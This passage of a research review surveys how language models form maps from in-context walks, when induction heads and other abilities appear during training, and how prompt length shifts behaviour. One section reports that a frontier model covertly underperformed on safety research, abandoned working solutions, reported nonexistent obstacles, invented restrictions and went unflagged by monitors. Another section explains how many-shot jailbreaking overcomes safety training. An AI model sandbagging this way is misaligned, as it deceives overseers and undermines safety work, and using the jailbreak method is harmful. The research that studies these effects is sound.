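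Previous-token heads also do not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since they work from the start of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible reason. They assume that each layer's attention selects a set of words that depends only on the current word, and averages them roughly in proportion to how often they have occurred. The vectors for each word then approach a fixed value, with an error of at most $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ at position $k$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, so halving this bound takes four times as much text. Each further layer averages again, which makes neighbours more alike.

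The theory assumes its attention patterns rather than deriving them. In real models, the assumed patterns accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections. It is still unclear which heads do the averaging. Induction heads are candidates, but the grid remained when Arditi removed the 32 strongest.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested the by-product claim more directly by removing the map and leaving the heads in place. For one fixed arrangement of words, Ransome found three directions that contained most of the map across ten walks, and deleted them from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Ablating 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the map as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance.

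Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help the model. But the deleted directions are also the ones along which the 16 words differ most, and they probably carry information about the preceding word. An induction circuit needs both kinds of information. The experiment shows that the model uses some information in those directions, but that information may not be the layout of the grid.

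### Representations that form but go unused

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use a map learned in context for more than taking the next step, as someone who knows a city can say what lies two blocks south of the station without having walked that route. They tested four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They called a representation *inert* if it can be read from the activations but plays no part in the answer.

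Their first test changed only the position of the walk. When the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. They often failed when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The maps in the activations were about equally good in both cases, perhaps slightly better in the second. Copying could be a simple explanation for the failures, although the study did not test it. When the current token is a formatting mark, an induction head has no earlier step of the walk to repeat.

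In the second test, *adaptive world modelling*, the prompt contained a walk followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid". The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the model was about 40% accurate for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

Even this overstates how much the models understood. For the one-step rule, a model that picked any word that had appeared next to the given one would be right 33% of the time. That shortcut doesn't work for the two-step rule, but another one does. The rule's six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words, so a model that picked any of the four unused words except the one in the question would also be right a third of the time.

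The models could usually follow the rules when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. The map in the models' activations was also less accurate for the example pairs than for the walk, so it seems not to have carried over to the part of the prompt where the models had to use it. Walks of about 1,500 words did not help.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could apply the rules. They could often recognize that a walk came from a grid of a certain size. Hints about the grid improved accuracy but didn't make it perfect.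 These models are now more than a year old, so their failures are weak evidence about what the best current models can do.

### Worked examples that bring the map into use

A model may leave a representation unused because the prompt doesn't show that the task requires it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues repeated the two-step task with up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk and solved pairs, with the words in different places, so the model could not copy the answer from one demonstration to the next.

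Demonstrations improved accuracy on nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models studied most closely, accuracy rose on all five kinds of graph, with smaller gains from later demonstrations. Demonstrations helped even when they came from a different kind of graph. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three demonstrations, all of which put the same words in the same places.

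Adding demonstrations to the prompt moved the map to almost perpendicular directions in the model's activations, so a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The demonstrations did not improve the map. Its normalized Dirichlet energy hardly changed, and neither did the accuracy of a linear probe that gave each word a position and predicted which words were neighbours.

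To test whether the model used the map, the researchers erased the directions the probe relied on, then trained a new probe and repeated the process many times. Compared with erasing random directions, this hurt predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations. This is the best evidence so far that a model can use such a map. But it has the same weakness as Ransome's test, because the erased directions could contain other information the task needs. As Matsutani and colleagues discuss, some of the gain may also come from learning to rule out words already used in the examples.

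### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate copying from knowledge of the whole graph by giving Llama-3.1-8B two graphs in the same prompt. Each prompt switched between walks on a four-by-four grid and walks on a ring of 16 words, in segments of 100 tokens. They conclude that the model has two mechanisms working in parallel, one that copies steps and one that represents the graph's structure. This is plausible, but their evidence for the second mechanism is weaker than they suggest.

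In one version, the grid and the ring used the same 16 words. The researchers report that when walks on the two graphs were mixed equally, both graphs were visible in perpendicular parts of the activations, and they argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But principal components are perpendicular by definition, so finding the graphs along different components does not show that the model represents them separately. The researchers judged the result from plots and did not measure how the components line up with each graph, which they left for later work. They also did not check what neighbour mixing would produce from the same walks.

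Normalized Dirichlet energy, the researchers' one measure of how well the representations match the graph, should fall as the match improves. It rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens, although the researchers describe the representations and the accuracy as changing together. The rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so it is not evidence that the match got worse. Sixteen unrelated vectors would score about 1.07, which suggests that the representations had some structure at both lengths and that this structure did not clearly grow.

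They then used activation patching at the last position on 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each graph, and both prompts ended with the same word. They measured how far the model's preference moved towards the graph that the activation came from, where 0 means no change and 1 a complete switch. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. The layer 30 result is less informative because only the final layer or two remain, so the copied activation already contains most of the answer, however the model arrived at it.

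To rule out copying, the researchers looked separately at steps that had never occurred in the prompt that received the patch. By layer 26, the patch favoured these steps too. But the patched activation came from the other prompt, where these steps were valid. A 1,400-word walk on the grid takes each of its 48 possible steps about 29 times, so the model could have copied the steps while processing that prompt, and the patch could have transferred the result.

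The steering experiment is more useful. The researchers subtracted the average activation for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts, and added a multiple of the difference to new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model's activations therefore contain a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt and affects its predictions. Steering had much less effect on steps that had not occurred in the prompt, where a real map of the graph should help most.

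### Steps that the prompt never showed

The clearest way to rule out copying is to test steps that never appear in the prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. The walk was on a hidden four-by-four grid, where each location had four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step the prompt showed one of the four at random. The researchers left out all transitions between certain pairs of words, even though their locations were neighbours.

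After about 2,000 tokens, the model still favoured valid neighbours on those missing transitions, though less strongly than on transitions in the prompt. A circuit that recalls only exact pairs could not do this, but an induction head that matches similar words might, because the four words at each location had related meanings. For example, if "cat" has appeared before "bread" in the prompt but "dog" has not, a head that matches "dog" to "cat" could still predict "bread" after "dog".

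Another of their tests gives weaker evidence. On an ordinary six-by-six grid, showing the test sequence once earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, which they take as a sign that the model does not rely only on copying. But a walk of 1,024 words already takes each of that grid's 120 possible steps eight or nine times on average, so a model that copies pairs of words would gain little from seeing those pairs once more.

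In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes in which no single letter reveals the process's hidden state. Predicting these sequences as well as possible requires tracking a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given all the letters so far. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations with peak $R^2$ values of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Overwriting this part of the activations with a suitable belief state left predictions about as good as before, while using an unrelated one made them much worse.

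This goes beyond recalling pairs and shows that models can form and use a representation of something the prompt never states. It does not rule out copying based on longer matches. For each type of process, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as good as those of a method that uses only the last three to five letters. An induction head that matches several tokens could do something similar.

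### Stating the new order outright

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (July 2026) told the model the new order of the week directly instead of conveying it through a random walk. Their prompt listed the seven days in a scrambled order and declared that order the only valid one. They then used a rank correlation to compare the distances between the days' representations with the distances expected if the days were arranged in a ring. In the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the ordinary week.

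This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier weekday result, because the two studies measured activations at different tokens. Park and colleagues averaged activations at the day words, while David and Fomin read the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. David and Fomin also found the ordinary order at the day word, and the new order appeared only by the end of the sentence. A model can therefore keep a word's usual meaning at the word itself and compute its temporary role at a later token.

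They also replaced the activation for one day with that for another. In every case, the model then named the day after the substitute, using the new order if the prompt had stated it and the ordinary order if not. Chance accuracy would be one in seven. But the prompt lists the whole new order, so the model could have found the next day by copying. That explanation fits its accuracy on questions about moving one to six days ahead, which was 57% when it answered immediately and 100% when it wrote out the steps.

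Copying adjacent words explains another of their results less well. Their prompt described a family tree of ordinary nouns, with sentences such as "P is the parent of A and B". Words at the same depth ended up close together, and parents and children were the farthest apart. Copying should instead bring parents and children together, because the prompt names them side by side. Part of the pattern may come from grammar, since the word at the top appears only as a parent and those at the bottom only as children.

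Smaller models did much worse. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the ordinary order of the week stayed dominant. Llama-3.1-8B, which most of the grid experiments used, barely formed the new ring, with a correlation of 0.08. Its reliance on copying may therefore be a poor guide to how larger and newer models handle the same prompts.

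## Forecasts tested: when an ability will appear in training

Large models performed much better on the reordered weekdays than small ones. Gaps like this are central to a long dispute about whether anyone can predict when a model will gain an ability.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent* abilities, at which models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then suddenly improve. The average loss falls smoothly as models grow, so it doesn't help predict such a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. An answer with several digits counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady progress on single digits can look like a jump. A score that gives partial credit would show steadier progress. Similarly, a combined skill can seem to appear suddenly when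 a model learns each concept gradually.

Later work found that scoring explains many jumps but not all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured the probability that models gave to the right answer on two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects. Even this smooth measure stayed flat at first and then began to rise. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis left unexplained about 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps.

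Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas a forecast during training concerns one model over time. However, Snell and colleagues found that checkpoints with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights performed about equally well at the same training loss. A larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so a jump in performance between sizes can also appear during training.

### Two outcomes from one set-up

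To separate the effect of a model's size from that of its random seed, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with 200 seeds per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

A gradual rise in the share of successful runs can look like a jump. Suppose 20%, 40% and 60% of runs succeed at three increasing model sizes. If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by a success. The scoring did not create the split between successful and failed runs, because the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

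Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two heads per layer. However, most runs succeeded only when the models were larger still. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would therefore tend to overestimate how large a model must be to learn the task.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead reset the last attention layer and the output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The copies also formed two groups in their loss on the questions,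 but not in their ordinary training loss, so a developer watching only the training loss could not have told which copies would fail.

This result is weaker evidence about real pretraining than the addition experiment is about small models. The copies shared most of their weights at the start, and they split mainly by whether they had learned to answer in the required format. Still, the result agrees with the split between seeds that Nguyen and Reddy found in their small network.

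### A law for when induction heads form

The timing of induction heads varies much less between seeds. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider studied what determines this timing by training GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048.

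For each run they plotted the highest induction score of any head, fitted three connected straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the onset. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The remaining runs, together with six Pythia models, gave 35 onsets. The number of updates $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ before onset were approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

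According to this law, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. The model therefore learns more from an update that contains more tokens, but the gain is less than proportional to the number of tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the law's accuracy, because both numbers contain the factor $BC$, which varies about 4,000-fold across the runs. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and used it to predict the logarithm of the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

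Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights. The seed made little difference either. The researchers trained models with six combinations of batch and context size, using three seeds for each, and the onsets for each combination had a standard deviation of about 16% or less. But when they fitted the law to those six combinations alone, the batch-size exponent for updates changed from −0.37 to −0.47, so the exponents are not reliable to two decimal places.

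In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, a longer context makes the induction circuit appear earlier, but in Gibson and colleagues' theory and Muşat and colleagues' minimal task, it delays the circuit. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context gives the attention head more positions to search, which makes the match harder to find, but in ordinary text also adds tokens to each update and brings more repeated phrases into view. These benefits seem to outweigh the harder search in their experiments, whereas artificial recall tasks mainly measure the search.

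### The law applied to Pythia

Each Pythia update uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the law gives

$$N = e^{13.26}\times 1024^{0.63}\times 2048^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 79 \times 18 \approx 0.8 \text{ billion tokens},$$

or about 390 updates. This is not a blind forecast, because the six Pythia models were among the 35 that determined the formula.

Measurements of the checkpoints put the change slightly later. Howe found that the highest induction score rose from 0.02 at 1.07 billion tokens to 0.93 at 2.1 billion, the next public checkpoint.

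Part of the difference comes from the definition of onset. Suppose the score stays at zero until update 400 and then rises in a straight line to 0.9 at update 1,000. The curve bends at update 400, after 0.84 billion tokens, and passes 0.5 at update 733, after 1.54 billion. Dating induction heads by the bend would therefore put their onset 0.7 billion tokens earlier than dating them by a threshold of 0.5.

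The predicted onset also depends on how copying is measured. Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate laws to other signs of copying, such as how often the model's top prediction completes a repeated random sequence. For Pythia, these laws predict the first bend between about 0.7 and 0.95 billion tokens. All of these values are earlier than 1.07 billion, where Howe's score was still flat, so the law probably places Pythia's onset somewhat too early even on its own definition. An error of about 30% is modest for a formula with two inputs, but it would matter to someone deciding which checkpoints to save.

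### Repeated word pairs

The law leaves out the training text, which can determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of 64-token training passages that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. A larger share made the induction score rise faster and higher but had no clear effect on when it began to rise. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

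To see what kind of repetition matters, they measured two properties of a text. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of these, only A and E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

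They then trained 60 models on artificial text that kept the word-pair statistics of English but had a chosen frequency and reliability. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the numbers swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because an induction head predicts that what followed a token last time will follow it again, and more chances to make that prediction do not help if it is usually wrong.

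Repetition alone was not enough to produce clear induction heads. In artificial languages where each token was independent of the one before it, no head passed the usual test for them even when the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9, although other measures showed some partial copying. Near the boundary, giving words frequencies like those in natural language helped, and so did including groups of words with similar uses.

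### Learning where to look

It may be harder to predict when abilities will appear if they depend on more than the simple copying that induction heads do. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a few short prompts to Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, each size trained with ten seeds. The prompts included a string of numbers to repeat, a numbered list to continue, and a sentence to complete with the name of a gift's recipient. The researchers dated each ability to the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

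The point in training at which models learned to repeat the string varied widely between seeds. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token, a smooth measure, also jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Because the researchers counted an ability only if the final checkpoint had it, a model that learned it and then lost it would count as a failure. This could affect small models in particular, since the induction score of Pythia-70M falls during training.

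To find out what had changed at the jump, the researchers used a form of activation patching. They took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. The earlier model attended to the same positions as the later one but still used its own values and MLPs. Patching the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model could therefore already do the rest of the computation but did not attend to the right positions.

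This result is less surprising than it may seem, because copying is mostly a matter of attending to the right place. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. On other prompts for the copying task, the influential heads in the largest models overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, but the overlap was far from complete.

Experiments on artificial data support the idea that attention is the bottleneck. In one task, each cell in a row changed according to its own value and those of its two neighbours, so the model had to attend to three cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention scores towards the three relevant cells, the models started learning almost immediately. More attention heads also sped up learning, perhaps because each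 head is another chance to find the right pattern. That would help to explain why abilities appear earlier in larger models.

This seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found no effect of model size. But they measured when the score of the best induction head first rose, whereas Baherwani and colleagues measured when models began to answer particular prompts correctly, which requires several heads to work together. Induction heads could start to form at about the same time in models of all sizes, while the abilities that build on them take longer to develop in small models.

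More training usually means more data, so an abrupt change could depend on either. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two by training small versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on fixed data sets of different sizes and evaluating each model at its best checkpoint. Attention heads that link grammatically related words appeared over a narrow range of data-set sizes. Some sudden changes during training may therefore reflect how much text the model has seen, not only how long gradient descent takes to find a solution.

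### Forecasting a single run

The induction law predicts that the ability will appear at the same point in training for every run with the same batch and context size. Howe, working alone with one graphics card, tried to forecast when it would appear in individual runs by looking for a *precursor*, an internal change that reliably comes before the ability. The precursor was the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit.

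Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. Howe used a previous-token score of 0.10 in a first-layer head as an alarm, to forecast when repetition would lower the loss on random sequences by at least 2. A drop of 2 means the model gives the right token about seven times the probability. The models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm. They reached it in nearly the same order as their alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

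A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the rule's threshold with hindsight. It mostly detected the change as it was happening. Howe therefore reports the warning time along with the correlation.

Howe used 15 of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast that the event should come 825 to 1,125 steps later. For an alarm at step 5,500, for example, the forecast is between steps 6,325 and 6,625. Howe then tested this rule on new set-ups without changing it.

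| Test | What was new | Forecast interval | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds | Only the seed | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | A wider model and less repetition | The same | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | The same | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

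The interval changed for the last test because the delay between the alarm and the event was not constant. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The ratio of the event's step to the alarm's step was much steadier across 80 runs, typically about 1.19. The new rule, based on this ratio, transfers better but is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts the event between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range almost as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 seeds. Within a single set-up, it therefore adds little to knowing when earlier runs changed.

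### The language that broke the rule

A forecasting rule also has to avoid predicting an ability that never appears. Howe trained some models on text without repetition and others with only one layer, so none could develop induction. In the first artificial language, the alarm never went off for these models. But in that language the next token depended only on the current one, so attending to the previous token was useless without repetition.

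Howe then built a language in which the next token also depended on the previous one. This made previous-token heads useful even without induction, and the original rule gave false alarms in all ten models that could not develop induction. The revised rule requires a previous-token head and the first slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in these ten models or in the ten trained on the first language without repetition. In the new language, it also ranked ten successful runs perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

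Ordinary text is more like this second language, since previous-token heads are useful on their own there too, so the simple rule would be a poor guide. The order of events does carry over. Howe found a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copying in an OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, and a score of 0.43 and only weak copying in an OLMo checkpoint at 8 billion. Both models copied well by the next checkpoint Howe examined, but those checkpoints, at 21 billion tokens for OLMo-2 and 12 billion for OLMo, came too late to measure the delay.

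The blind tests are a strength because most other evidence of early warning relies on hindsight. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before each test, but not in an independent registry. All the scored forecasts concern one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The final rules raised no false alarms in 33 models that could not develop induction, a result compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

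### Forecasts from fine-tuned smaller models

For most abilities nobody knows a precursor. Snell and colleagues avoid the need for one by fine-tuning. A model that cannot yet do a task from a few examples in its prompt may do it after fine-tuning on thousands, and the more examples it gets, the earlier in pretraining this works. They describe accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

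$$\text{accuracy} = a\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\; 0\big) + b, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

They fit the constants to fine-tuned models and then reduce $D$ to the number of examples that fit in a prompt. Take the simplest case, $\alpha = 1$, and suppose improvement starts at a loss of 2.2 with 5,000 examples and at 2.1 with 500. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, so a prompt with five examples should start to work at a loss of 1.9.

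They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight model, which performed at or near chance, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the forecast worked with about a quarter of the computation that the first successful model needed. For CommonsenseQA and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it needed about half.

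An error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in the predicted model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, they predicted that improvement would start at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-weight model. They estimated that reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model of that size exists to check the forecast. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and they expect the method to work less well for abilities that combine many skills. Developers of the strongest current models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining, which this formula leaves out.

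### A change that nobody forecast

All of these forecasts start with a known ability and a test for it. But in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI described a change in its frontier model GPT-6 Astra that researchers there first noticed in everyday use. During safety research, the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

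Once the researchers had a test, they could go back through the checkpoints. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article about the report, the gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 percentage points by the end. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's written reasoning, a natural place to look for a precursor, contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem. Thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

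OpenAI did not find the exact cause, even though it had data that outside researchers rarely get, including the checkpoints, the training data and the programs that graded the model's answers. IT之家 reports that one grader in reinforcement learning scored hidden underperformance somewhat higher than open refusal or full effort on certain tests, but the researchers could not establish that it was responsible. Training on one fine-tuning data set made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. Subtracting the weight changes linked to that data set from the finished model removed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the data set alone could explain the behaviour.

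## Forecasts tested: how behaviour will change as the prompt grows

A trained model's behaviour can also change within a single prompt, sometimes as abruptly as an ability appears during training. For example, a model that almost never gives callous answers may start giving them once its prompt contains a few dozen examples of them. Such changes are much easier to study than changes during training, because researchers can lengthen a prompt at will and repeat the test hundreds of times.

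### A starting belief and accumulating evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat the examples in a prompt as evidence for a behaviour, such as answering as a narcissist would. After $N$ examples, the probability of the behaviour is

$$p = \sigma\big(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

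Here $b$ is the log-odds of the behaviour before any examples, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose value. The researchers use $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$ because language models learn less from each further example, which is also why Wurgaft and colleagues discounted training steps.

With $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability rises from 0.2% with no examples to 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The first 16 examples add about 12 percentage points and the next 20 add 38, so the change looks sudden even though each example adds less evidence than the one before.

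The second part of the model covers *activation steering*, which pushes a model towards a behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream, as in the graph-tracing experiments. The researchers assume that steering with strength $m$ adds a constant $a\,m$ to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. The behaviour then becomes more likely than not at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

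In the example, adding 2 to the log-odds through steering lowers this crossover from 36 examples to 16, and subtracting 2 raises it to 64.

### How well the curve predicted new conditions

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether the model would make a statement, and the model answers yes or no as the persona would. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to a new question.

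They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to averages over 100 random prompts per condition, each time leaving out some steering strengths to predict later. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossovers. For probabilities, it was 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula did less well on traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, with a correlation of 0.87.

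Describing hundreds of conditions with four numbers is impressive, but the test was easier than it sounds. Many of the omitted steering strengths were only 0.1 away from one used in the fit, and the fit included every prompt length. The results support the claim that the effects of examples and steering add together, but they don't show that data from short prompts can be used to predict behaviour in long ones. When steering is very strong, the effects no longer add, and answers drift towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples.

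### Predicting long prompts from short ones

Arora and colleagues had already run the harder test. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve for a learner that is unsure which task the examples come from. Rearranged, it gives the probability of the next correct answer after $n$ examples as

$$p_n = w_n P_+ + (1-w_n)P_-, \qquad w_n = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-} + K n \ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right).$$

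$P_+$ is the probability of the answer under the demonstrated task, and $P_-$ is its probability under other tasks. The demonstrated task has prior probability $\rho_+$, and the other tasks have prior probability $\rho_-$. $K$ measures how much the model learns from one example.

This curve also starts from a prior and adds evidence, but the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, which makes the transition sharper. If the log-odds start at −6 and reach zero at 36 examples, as before, the weight $w_n$ on the demonstrated task is 3% after 16 examples and 99% after 64, compared with 12% and 88% under the belief-dynamics formula.

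Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with two power laws and a logistic curve, first on small transformers trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text. They fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve had a typical error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% to 11.4% for the other three.

On seven real language models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the four curves fitted about equally well. Their average errors were 16% to 17%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. These were fits to whole curves rather than forecasts. The researchers left out the last 10% of each model's context window because many models got worse near the end, a decline that none of these smooth curves would have predicted.

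### Behaviours that training has made rare

Both Bayesian curves imply that a behaviour can return if training has only made it unlikely. In 2024, Anil and colleagues described *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which a long series of examples overcomes a model's training against harmful answers. In the belief-dynamics formula, such training could lower $b$, making the behaviour rarer at first, or lower $\gamma$, making the examples less effective. Lowering $b$ from −6 to −12 cuts the initial odds from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 160,000, but moves the crossover only from 36 examples to 144. Only a $\gamma$ of zero would rule out a crossover.

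Arora and colleagues tested which of these happens in practice by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. According to their fits, tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviours but did not stop the model from adopting them after enough examples.

This result comes from one pair of models, and the results from the small transformers were more mixed. A little fine-tuning on one task mainly changed the priors, but more fine-tuning also reduced the probabilities that the models gave to correct answers on the other tasks. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed those probabilities more, and all four curves then fitted worse. Heavier safety training could therefore do more than lower a prior, and a curve fitted beforehand may no longer apply.

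### Wrong and swapped labels

Classification tasks make it simpler to create a conflict between the prompt and what a model already knows. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with random labels and found that accuracy barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

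However, random labels give the model no competing rule to learn. With two labels, about half of the random ones are right, so the evidence for the usual meaning and for the reverse cancels out, and the model relies on its prior. Swapping every label is a stronger test because all the examples then support the same new rule.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 examples per label. They counted the original label as correct, so a model that followed the swapped labels would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% accuracy. Small models changed much less, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The researchers concluded that the ability to override a label's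 usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

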